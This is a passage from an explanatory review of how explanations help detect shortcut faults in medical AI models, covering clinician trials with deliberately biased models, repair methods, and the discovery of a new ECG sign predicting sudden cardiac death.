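| Where is the signal? | Shows it, if the signal has a location | Shows it, if the change is visible |
| What property of that area matters? | Rarely shows it | Often shows it, if an expert can name the change |
| Would this property alone change the output? | Needs a separate edit | Needs a separate edit, unless nothing else changed |

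A generator may produce unnatural counterfactual images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports a test of whether experts could tell generated images from real ones. They could not do so for photographs of the retina, but they recognised generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance. This test is worth copying because a classifier may respond to a trace left by the generator, just as shuffled inputs can produce responses that no real case would. Once a dermatologist suspects that colour balance affects the classifier, the next step is to change only the colour balance of real photographs and measure the effect.

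### Faults that nobody suspected

Someone must suspect a signal before they can edit it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can help when nobody suspects the signal. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. They made some networks faulty by adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so they knew which signal the explanations should reveal.

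They then confirmed the fault by adding the signal to images that each network had put in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if this moved over 85% of those images into the marked class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%. They tested three types of explanation on these networks. Feature attribution produced heat maps. TCAV, a concept method, measured how much the output depended on user-defined concepts. Influence functions ranked the training images by their effect on a prediction.

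If the tester knew about the tag and used tagged images, all three methods could indicate the fault. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the heat maps of faulty networks scored 0.47 to 0.88 against a perfect map that highlights only the tag. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes once the tester had defined them as concepts. Heat maps and TCAV both had trouble detecting the blur, even when the tester knew about it.

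The heat maps also highlighted the tag in sound networks, which ignored it. On tagged images, these networks' maps had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 with the same perfect map. For dog breeds, the simplest attribution method highlighted the tag more accurately in the sound network (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71). A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag, but it is a reason to edit the tag and check whether the output changes.

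A tester who doesn't know about the tag may never look at a tagged image. On untagged images, neither TCAV with ordinary medical concepts nor the influence rankings could distinguish faulty networks from sound ones. The heat maps of the two kinds of network differed, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods. But the images contained no tag, so the difference did not show what was wrong. Heat maps from two sound networks with different random starts might also differ that much.

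Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The table gives the median answers for the faulty classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Not told about possible false signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
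| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people less enthusiastic, but only those who had TCAV and knew what to look for leaned towards rejection. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since people who saw influential training images also gave a 3 to the classifier that was sound.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown faults than these results suggest. They objected that the earlier measures use different units for different methods, and that some give a high score even to random noise. Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each kind of false signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 faulty and 70 sound networks to tell which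 kind of network had produced them. The method's score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Explanation | Score on flat shapes | Score on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On the 3D shapes, heat maps revealed the fault at least 98% of the time, even for images that lacked the signal and came from classes never paired with it, though a person looking at these maps would see nothing wrong.

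Both papers find that people have trouble reading an unknown fault from an explanation, and Cardozo and colleagues add that the explanation often contains the information needed to detect it. However, their classifier learned from 70 networks with the same fault it had to detect, and a hospital whose model has an unsuspected fault would have no such examples. It would be more relevant to train the classifier on two kinds of false signal and test whether it recognises a third. The study also used pictures of simple shapes, which are much more uniform than X-rays.

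The skin audit used a different method. The generator altered colour balance and the dermatologists only had to recognise the change, so no one had to suspect colour balance beforehand. This is better evidence that explanations can reveal unsuspected faults, although nobody knows how many other faults the audit missed.

Developers can also search the data for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one hard-to-see property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays in a data set from the negative ones, the property is a potential shortcut. The method found that sharpness and contrast were both potential shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but found neither shortcut in three collections that medical professionals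 had assembled. It can find faults that people would not see, but only in properties that someone has thought to test.

### How repairs fail

The most direct repair is to remove the signal from the data, but this can make the explanation look right while part of the fault remains. For X-rays, it might mean covering the side markers or removing everything except the lungs. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux tried the second approach. Their heat maps then matched the areas that radiologists considered important, but the experiments still showed a bias between data sets. Sharpness and contrast, for example, are as visible inside the lungs as outside them.

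*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that more data may not help either. If all the new positives and negatives come from the same two sources as before, the shortcut still separates them perfectly. Positive and negative images from the same hospitals, machines and period are more useful than a larger number in which the positives and negatives come from different ones. The paper offers software that summarises a collection and selects images for people to review.

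A second kind of repair leaves the signal in place and penalises the model for relying on it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a version in 2017 that penalises the slope of the output with respect to forbidden inputs. In simplified form, training minimises

prediction error + λ Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

where the sum covers the forbidden pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This requires someone to say which pixels are forbidden, which is easy for a marker and impossible for colour balance. A small slope also doesn't guarantee a small effect. Let m be 0 if an X-ray has no marker and 1 if it has one, and suppose the output is

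f(m) = 3m² − 2m³

The slope is 6m − 6m², which is zero at m = 0 and m = 1, so the penalty is zero for every real image even though adding the marker raises the output from 0 to 1. Penalising the difference between the outputs for an X-ray with and without its marker avoids this problem, provided the edit leaves no trace.

Other penalties discourage the network from keeping any information about where an image came from. They work only if there is some overlap between source and diagnosis. If all positives come from one source and all negatives from another, whatever predicts the disease also predicts the source, so removing information about the source also removes information about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues note that this rules out a popular group of methods for COVID-19 data sets like theirs.

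The third option is to edit the trained model. This is simple for an additive model, within the limits described above. In a neural network, removing the direction that a probe finds may leave the same information elsewhere in the network.

### An audit of hospital notes

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) combined attribution with the first kind of repair in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*. Their model reads hospital notes and predicts whether a patient will go home the day after elective spine surgery. The data came from 1,956 hospital stays at one medical centre, 438 of which ended the day after surgery.

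They expected phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow" to cause problems because they report a doctor's plan, and filtering the notes by date had not removed them. The researchers trained BioClinicalBERT, a small language model for medical text, and used SHAP to find the words that contributed most to its predictions. They masked a word if it ranked near the top and appeared on a list they had drawn up beforehand, which included "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". They then retrained the model on the masked notes and tested both versions on unmasked ones.

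| Measure | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges that the model finds | 68% | 57% |
| Share of its next-day predictions that are right | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score (mean squared error of the probabilities; lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the repaired model identified 57 instead of 68, and its false alarms fell from about 43 to 29. Its probabilities also became more accurate on average. Cho and colleagues consider the loss of AUC acceptable because the model relies less on the doctors' plans. A successful repair would lower the AUC if the old score depended on a shortcut, but a repair that simply damaged the model would lower it too.

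The experiment cannot fully separate these possibilities. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare their masking with masking random words, which might also have made the model more cautious. They ran SHAP again to judge how much the model still relied on discharge language. A more direct test would delete the phrases from the test notes and measure how much each model's predictions change. They also did not test either model at another hospital.

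The masking was also incomplete. In the paper's own example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" becomes "Likely home [MASK] if pain controlled", which still reveals the discharge plan. The researchers add that a model may infer a hidden word from its context or learn to treat the mask as a signal. Because only listed words were masked, the audit could confirm suspicions about discharge language but could not repair a fault that nobody had anticipated.

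The selection of notes may have created such a fault. For patients who went home the next day, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they describe removing notes from the day before discharge onwards, which could leave notes from several days after the operation. Any mention of a second day in hospital would then reveal a longer stay. The researchers also say that the model used only notes from the day of surgery, which would rule out this leak, but such details are best settled before running SHAP.

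Whether the doctors' plans count as a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. If a hospital wants to know how many beds will be free tomorrow, a surgeon's note that a patient will probably go home is excellent evidence, and masking it needlessly makes the forecast worse. But a model that repeats the surgeon's plan is useless if the hospital wants an independent view of whether the patient is ready to leave.

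For the second purpose, the hospital may not need to repair the language model. Cho and colleagues also trained models on structured records such as procedure codes, age and laboratory results. The best of these had an AUC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042, better than either version of the language model, and its inputs included no sentences about going home. If the procedure codes were on file before the prediction, replacing the language model would be better than repairing it.

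## Whether people notice a faulty model from its explanations

A hospital that uses medical knowledge to debug a model needs someone with that knowledge to notice the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Researchers can test whether such review works by giving people a model with a known fault and measuring how often they notice it.

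### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at Michigan, led a randomised trial of this kind with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, participants saw two cases without AI, then six with it, then one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

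Three of the six AI cases used predictions from an ordinary model, and the other three used predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see heat maps as well. The heat maps should have revealed the fault, because for the age-biased model they highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

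Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far this changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of the predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased models, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have recovered none of the loss or more than half of it, but almost certainly not all of it. They also seemed to add 1.5 points when the model was sound, so there is little sign that clinicians used them specifically to catch bad advice.

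AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. A warning might have helped, although in the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning made a difference with only one of three types of explanation. Each clinician also saw just three biased cases. Somebody who looked through 50 heat maps at once would have a better chance of noticing that they repeatedly highlighted the bones. The trial's findings therefore apply more to doctors treating patients than to a team that audits a model before the hospital installs it.

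### Doctors and lay people diagnosing skin disease

In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of explanation and found that doctors resisted wrong advice much better than lay people did. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Every participant saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Some saw only these, while others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that accepts images.

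The 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about exactly ten of them. Its advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended heavily on whether the advice was right:

| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
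| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations come out best overall, but only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that is right a share a of the time, written explanations would raise accuracy only when

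4.8a > 6.5(1 − a), which means a > 0.58

A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore have picked the explanations that did most to hide errors. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated the extra loss at about 5 points, but the confidence interval is wide, from 0.3 to 9.3.

In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a layperson had no obvious reason to object.

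The 153 primary care doctors had a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, of which the AI diagnosed nine or ten correctly. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 21.5 points more often with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points with any type of explanation, and none of these changes was statistically significant. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's own department at Columbia (DBMI), Xu attributes this to expertise, saying that doctors can check an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence.

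These results are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only when the doctor would otherwise have been right, which was about one time in nine. A doctor who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis is no less accurate, but has still missed the AI's error.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were never right when the AI was wrong. These were more common among 320 medical students than among the doctors, by 6.7 points (0.4 to 13.0), which suggests that experience does help. But this measure has the same weakness. Suppose a doctor ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5% of the time. With an average of 2.5 AI errors per participant, the chance of getting all of those cases wrong is about

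0.885^2.5 ≈ 74%

so most doctors who paid no attention to the AI would still count as deferential.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that clinicians did best when the AI gave a diagnosis without an explanation. In the preprint, they did 8.1 points better with the diagnosis alone than with a written explanation, though the confidence interval runs from 4.4 points worse to 20.7 points better. But doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08).

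### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. The hospital clinicians started at 73% accuracy, so bad advice could lower it a lot, while the doctors looking at skin had low accuracy to begin with. The errors also differed. The biased models supplied half of the AI predictions in the trial and pushed clinicians towards common diseases that fitted the patient's symptoms, whereas the skin AI made its own, less frequent mistakes.

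Differences in expertise are unlikely to be the explanation. Wrong advice hurt the hospital clinicians' performance more, even though they were much better at their task than the primary care doctors were at theirs.

The order of viewing may have contributed, since the trial showed the AI's advice with the case, whereas some participants in the skin study gave their own diagnosis first. But when Xu and colleagues compared the two orders, final accuracy differed by only 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 for doctors, both well within the margin of error. When the AI's answer came with a written explanation, seeing it first raised the share of deferential doctors by 19 points, though this is the unreliable measure described above.

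A third experiment suggests that written explanations can mislead doctors too. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students with training in reading chest X-rays to judge 80 images each. The AI suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. When it was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy.

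Some experiments do find a benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with the same kind of AI without them. But the overall evidence is limited. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. Averages like these can also hide a failure to catch errors, as they did for the lay people.

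### Explanations that match expectations

A person can spot a fault only if the explanation is faithful, and an unfaithful one may look sensible. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond to explanations by separately varying whether they described the model correctly and whether they agreed with what experts know.

The researchers recruited 22 doctors and 22 computer science students, who decided whether to recommend a series of invented models, all supposedly 97% accurate. Each explanation was a hand-drawn heat map that highlighted either the right part of the image or an irrelevant one. It came with a score for how faithfully it described the model, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). Participants first learned what the score meant. One task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung. Another was to tell male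 butterflies from female ones, which they taught the students but not the doctors.

The table shows how much each property raised people's ratings of the model, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

| Change in the explanation | Doctors, X-rays | Taught students, butterflies | Untaught doctors, butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From disagreeing to agreeing with expert knowledge, when faithful | 1.81 | 1.50 | −0.10 |
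| From disagreeing to agreeing, when unfaithful | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| From unfaithful to faithful, when it agrees | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| From unfaithful to faithful, when it disagrees | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

After a correction for the study's 36 tests, the effects of agreement are significant in the first two columns, and so is the 0.80 in the last. The doctors paid attention to the score when they knew nothing about the subject, and much less when they could judge the picture themselves. The taught students did the same, so the cause seems to be knowledge of the subject, not medical training. (The students on the X-ray task, who had no such knowledge, showed no significant effect of either kind.)

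In the second row, doctors rated the model 1.11 points higher when an unfaithful heat map highlighted the diseased part of the lung than when it didn't, even though such a map carries almost no information about the model. They also rated a model with an unfaithful map of the diseased area about one point higher (1.81 − 0.82) than one with a faithful map of the wrong area. They were right to distrust the second model, since its map revealed a fault, but the unfaithful map should not have reassured them about the first.

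The groups were small and judged invented models, and real explanations are rarely so clearly faithful or unfaithful. But real users may be worse off, because Han and colleagues had to devise the faithfulness score themselves.

Developers can make the same mistake when they choose between explanation methods. Researchers often judge a method by whether its heat maps match the areas that experts consider important. If a model relies on a hospital's marker, that standard favours a method that wrongly highlights the lungs over one that correctly highlights the marker.

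### Data scientists and scrambled explanations

People who build models might be better at noticing a faulty one, since they know how explanations work. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Some used SHAP, and others used a glass-box model made of curves, like the one for pneumonia risk.

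The researchers had put faults in the data, such as replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. When asked directly about age and income, only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names, and three people noticed each of two other faults. In total, participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a detection. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

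Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw explanations that swapped the names of the most and least important inputs. They found the model less reasonable than the other participants did, but they were no more likely to mention suspicions about the model or the software, and they considered the model about as ready to deploy. About two-thirds of all participants gave it a favourable deployment rating.

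More experienced participants gave lower ratings. People who used the glass-box model read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, and were more sceptical of the model when the explanations were scrambled. An online survey gives people little reason to be careful, so data scientists may do better with their own models. Still, a vague sense that something is wrong is not enough if the model is deployed anyway. Reviewers could use a form to record a specific decision about each oddity, such as "investigate before deployment".

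### Testing the reviewers

A hospital can find out whether its own reviewers would catch a fault by giving them some models with known faults, mixed with sound ones. It can also include some false explanations, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) does. In that study, the researchers shuffled the reasons given for an insulin dose and did not tell the doctors. For a chest X-ray model, the combinations might look like this:

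| What the model uses | Explanation | What the reviewer sees | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital marker | Faithful | Marker highlighted | Repair the model |
| Hospital marker | Unfaithful | Lungs highlighted | Withhold approval until someone has tested the explanation |
| Lungs | Faithful | Lungs highlighted | Go on to further tests |
| Lungs | Unfaithful | Marker highlighted | Edit the marker to see whether it matters |

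Reviewers cannot tell the cases in the second and third rows apart, however much medical knowledge they have. Developers therefore have to check faithfulness by editing the images before they ask anyone to judge the explanations. If the explanation reveals the fault in a share r of faulty models, and reviewers act on what they see in a share s of those, the review catches a share rs of the faulty models, or 40% when r = 80% and s = 50%.

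Reviewers should also judge each case before they see the AI's answer. There is only weak evidence that this improves their final accuracy, but it lets the hospital count how often the AI turned a right judgment into a wrong one and how often a reviewer recognised that the AI was wrong. Without the first judgment, the hospital can't tell whether the AI misled a reviewer or the reviewer would have been wrong anyway.

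Asking reviewers which explanations they like is a poor substitute for testing whether the explanations help them notice a faulty model. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, 78% of participants ranked written explanations first or second out of four options, although they did worst with written explanations when the AI was wrong. Participants also believed the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, when both were equally accurate.

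The hospital needs to report false alarms alongside detections. A panel that rejects 60% of faulty models and 55% of sound ones is hardly using the explanations. The hospital also needs to plant enough faults to estimate the detection rate precisely. If a panel catches 14 out of 20, the rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The faults should be of several kinds, because reviewers who are good at spotting markers may still miss a shortcut based on contrast or the patient's age.

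## Learning new medicine from a trained model

Reviewers can catch a model's faults only where their own knowledge is right. For some diseases, the measure that doctors rely on predicts patients' futures poorly and a trained model does better. A disagreement between the two is then worth following up as a possible discovery. The model usually owes its advantage to training on what later happened to patients, not on doctors' labels. If training penalises squared errors, the two kinds of data lead towards different averages:

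trained on doctors' labels: E[doctor's reading | image]
trained on outcomes: E[what happened to the patient | image]

If all doctors overlook a sign, it doesn't affect their readings, so a model trained to predict those readings won't learn to use it. A model trained to predict patient outcomes can. But outcomes also depend on treatment, which is why asthma looked protective in the pneumonia records.

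An early example concerned knee pain. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from 0 to 4, on a scale developed decades ago among white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, so the extra pain seemed to come from outside the knee, for instance from stress. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' reported pain, rather than the grade, from knee X-rays. On 1,295 new patients, the network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain, and the grade explained 10%. Black patients' pain averaged 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the grade removed 9% of this gap, while adjusting for the network's score removed 43%.

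Neither score predicts one person's pain well, but the X-rays evidently showed something related to pain that the grade missed. Networks trained without any Black patients removed only about half as much of the gap as networks trained on mixed groups of the same size.

However, Pierson and colleagues could not say what the network had found. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists score accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's output. Heat maps showed that the knee mattered, but not which property of the knee. Doctors could have used the output without learning from it how to read an X-ray better.

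### Predicting sudden death from a heart tracing

In a paper published in *Nature* in June 2026, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues studied sudden cardiac death, which often begins with a dangerous heart rhythm. An implanted defibrillator can stop such a rhythm. Doctors decide who should get one mainly by using an ultrasound measurement called LVEF, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A value of 35% or less counts as reduced.

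The researchers linked 441,614 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from a Swedish region to death certificates. They trained a 64-layer network to predict sudden cardiac death from the tracing, and combined it with predictions of LVEF and of death from other causes. They left out recordings made after a patient received a defibrillator, because the device prevents some of the deaths the network is meant to predict.

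The figures here come from the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the paper, and describe the version the referees read. For that version, the researchers had trained the network on 30% of the data and tested it on another 30%. They planned to retrain it once on both parts, freeze it, and test it on the unused 40%. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* gives a slightly higher death rate for the group the published model flags, which suggests the result held up.

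The test data contained 89,414 recordings from 29,108 people under 80 who had no defibrillator. Sudden cardiac death followed 0.52% of the recordings within a year.

| High-risk group | Share of recordings | Followed by sudden death within a year | Share of all sudden deaths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk from the network | 1.8% | 6.1% | 20.4% |
| Reduced LVEF | 2.1% | 4.4% | 18.1% |

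The two groups are similar in size but mostly contain different people. Based on the breakdown in the file, about 80% of the recordings the network flagged came from people without a reduced LVEF, and over half came from people with no LVEF on record. Of the flagged recordings from people with no LVEF on record, 4.9% preceded a sudden death, which equals the median rate among untreated patients in the trials that established defibrillators as a treatment.

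The ultrasound still adds information beyond the network's prediction. Patients with both a high-risk ECG and a reduced LVEF had by far the worst survival. Patients who had an ultrasound also died suddenly more often than the network predicted, probably because doctors order the test over concerns that may not show up in the ECG.

A network could also predict sudden cardiac death well by recognising people who are generally very ill. To check this, the researchers measured how well the network predicted deaths that did not start with a dangerous rhythm. Its AUC was only 0.585, compared with 0.837 for sudden cardiac death in the main test.

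### Tests in other countries

The researchers then ran the network on 251,858 ECGs from the United States and 4,107 from Taiwan without retraining it. In Taiwan, where the outcome was cardiac arrest confirmed by detailed case reviews, the AUC was 0.769. In the US data, the outcome was dangerous heart rhythms instead of deaths, and the AUC was 0.792.

One referee objected that these groups were too unlike the Swedish one, and suggested moving the results to the supplement or dropping them. The Taiwanese patients had come to an emergency department, and the researchers had no true population rate of arrest for them. The researchers kept the results in the main text, arguing that no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect and that death certificates, case reviews and recorded rhythms are wrong in different ways. This is a good argument that the model isn't using a shortcut that works only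 in the Swedish data, but it doesn't show how many flagged patients would die in another country.

The referee also noticed that the network predicted dangerous rhythms better in the United States than in Sweden, where its AUC was 0.743. The authors gave two likely reasons. Predicted risks varied much more among Americans, which makes people easier to rank, and American hospitals have financial incentives to look for these rhythms and record them.

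Another referee asked how a new hospital could use a threshold defined as the riskiest 1.8% of Swedish recordings. The revised paper instead uses a fixed predicted risk of 4.0%. In the United States, this threshold flagged 22.6% of recordings, and 10.9% of those were followed by a dangerous rhythm within a year. A hospital can apply the fixed threshold without knowing about its local population, but it would still want to know beforehand whether it could follow up nearly a quarter of its patients.

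### Turning a risk score into a visible sign

To find out what the network was using, the researchers trained a second network to generate realistic heartbeats. The podcast Code & Cure describes it as a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each heartbeat into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. The process, called generative morphing, works roughly like this:

1. Convert a real low-risk heartbeat into the list of numbers.
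2. Change the numbers slightly, in a direction that raises the predicted risk of the rebuilt heartbeat.
3. Rebuild the heartbeat, and repeat until the predicted risk is high.

Cardiologists can watch the tracing change by viewing the successive heartbeats as a short film. Changing the tracing directly might raise the score by adding meaningless noise, but a generator trained only on real heartbeats tends to produce plausible ones. Researchers have used altered images in the same way to find faults in diagnostic models. But here the first network had already predicted deaths better than the standard measure, so an unfamiliar change might be a new sign.

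Cardiologists had already linked many of the changes to risk without the network's help. Patient Care Online (2026) mentions axis deviation, a shift in the overall direction of the heart's electrical signal. These known signs serve as a positive control, like running a new blood test on a sample known to contain the substance. If the morphing had produced none of them, any new sign would most likely have come from a fault in one of the two networks. Their presence raises the starting probability that a new sign is real, but the generator could still draw the known signs correctly and get the new one wrong.

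The new sign appeared in aVL, one of the 12 leads, or viewing angles, of a standard ECG. Each heartbeat produces a sharp spike called the QRS complex. In the high-risk versions, the end of the spike in aVL was slurred, meaning the line returned gradually instead of abruptly.

The researchers then measured the slur without either network, using a method available to anyone with a digital ECG. They calculated how steeply the line moves during the spike (the first difference between neighbouring points) and how abruptly that steepness changes (the second difference).

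| Predictor | AUC for sudden death | Sudden deaths among the riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Network with all 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |
| Separate network with aVL alone | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Steepness in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Change of steepness in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |

The slur is therefore a real but weak predictor. Even the 1.6% is about three times the average rate, but most of what the full network uses is still unidentified. The paper highlights these measurements as a source of hypotheses about the heart, not for their predictive power.

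### What the referees asked about the new sign

One referee was surprised that a single lead could matter so much, and asked whether the finding recurred and how the other leads performed. The authors replied that aVL had stood out visually in several runs. But when they calculated the same two measurements in every lead, most leads did about as well as aVL, and lead III had a slightly higher AUC. Networks trained on a single lead had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82.

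The authors said this challenged what they had believed. People could see the change most easily in aVL, but the information was spread across the tracing. Some of the overlap between leads is arithmetic, because the voltage in aVL is half the difference between leads I and III. That cannot explain why the chest leads also did well, which the authors suggest may reflect a diffuse process in the heart muscle.

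Another referee pointed out that the slur resembles a known condition, left anterior fascicular block, which also shifts the electrical axis. The paper therefore compared the two in a regression that also adjusted for heart rate and the standard ECG intervals. A drop of one standard deviation in steepness in aVL was associated with a rise of about 0.10 percentage points in the yearly rate of sudden death, and an equally large shift of the axis with a rise of about 0.08. So the slur adds some information beyond the known axis shift. The evidence for the change of steepness is weaker, because after the same adjustment that change still predicted dangerous rhythms but not sudden death.

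The same referee was disappointed that the authors had not released the trained network. They replied that they would like to, but that nobody knows how European privacy law applies to a model trained on patients' data. Until they release it, other groups can test the slur but not the risk score.

### What remains before clinical use

A defibrillator can prevent a death only if a dangerous heart rhythm would otherwise have caused it. In Sweden, recorded dangerous rhythms made up a smaller share of events in the highest-risk groups than in the others, and a referee asked whether more of the deaths in those groups were unpreventable. The authors suggested that the highest-risk patients may die before anyone records the rhythm. In their simulation, reducing testing by about 10% among the riskiest tenth was enough to produce the pattern. The simulation shows only that this explanation is possible,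 and the revised paper mentions both explanations.

The paper also estimates that defibrillators cut deaths from all causes by 60.3% among high-risk patients. But doctors had chosen who got the devices, so the patients with and without them differed in other ways. In the same analysis, lower-risk patients with a defibrillator even had more sudden deaths than those without one, presumably because doctors had correctly judged some of them to be in danger. As a check, applying the method to patients with a reduced LVEF gave a result close to that of the randomised trials. That is reassuring, but the trials did not test defibrillators in the patients whom only the network flags.

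Those patients now need their own trial. According to Scientific American, Obermeyer suggests using the ECG score to choose people for further tests and does not recommend implanting a defibrillator based on the score. This seems sensible because about 94 of every 100 flagged recordings were not followed by a sudden death within a year, which is a small problem if the next step is an ultrasound but a much larger one if it is surgery.

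### A search across thousands of concepts

The Swedish study began with one outcome and found one new sign. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, searched for thousands of possible signs at once, using abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients.

Three existing models converted each scan, report and laboratory history into a list of numbers. For each model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on data from patients at Stanford's main hospital. The autoencoders rewrite each list as a few active features from a large dictionary, and together they produced 4,285 features. As in the studies of texts, a language model named each feature by comparing active with inactive cases. To check each name, the researchers had the language model sort 40 new cases using only the name, and they repeated this check at other hospitals. Some features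 made sense only as a mixture of several findings.

Next, they tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses that patients first received one to four years after the scan. That made 604,185 tests, so they required a p-value below

0.05 / 604,185 ≈ 0.00000008

and found 4,463 associations, involving 397 features. They then applied the same dictionary, unchanged, to patients who had played no part in the search:

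| New patients | Number | Associations that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's main hospital | 3,667 | 69.3% |
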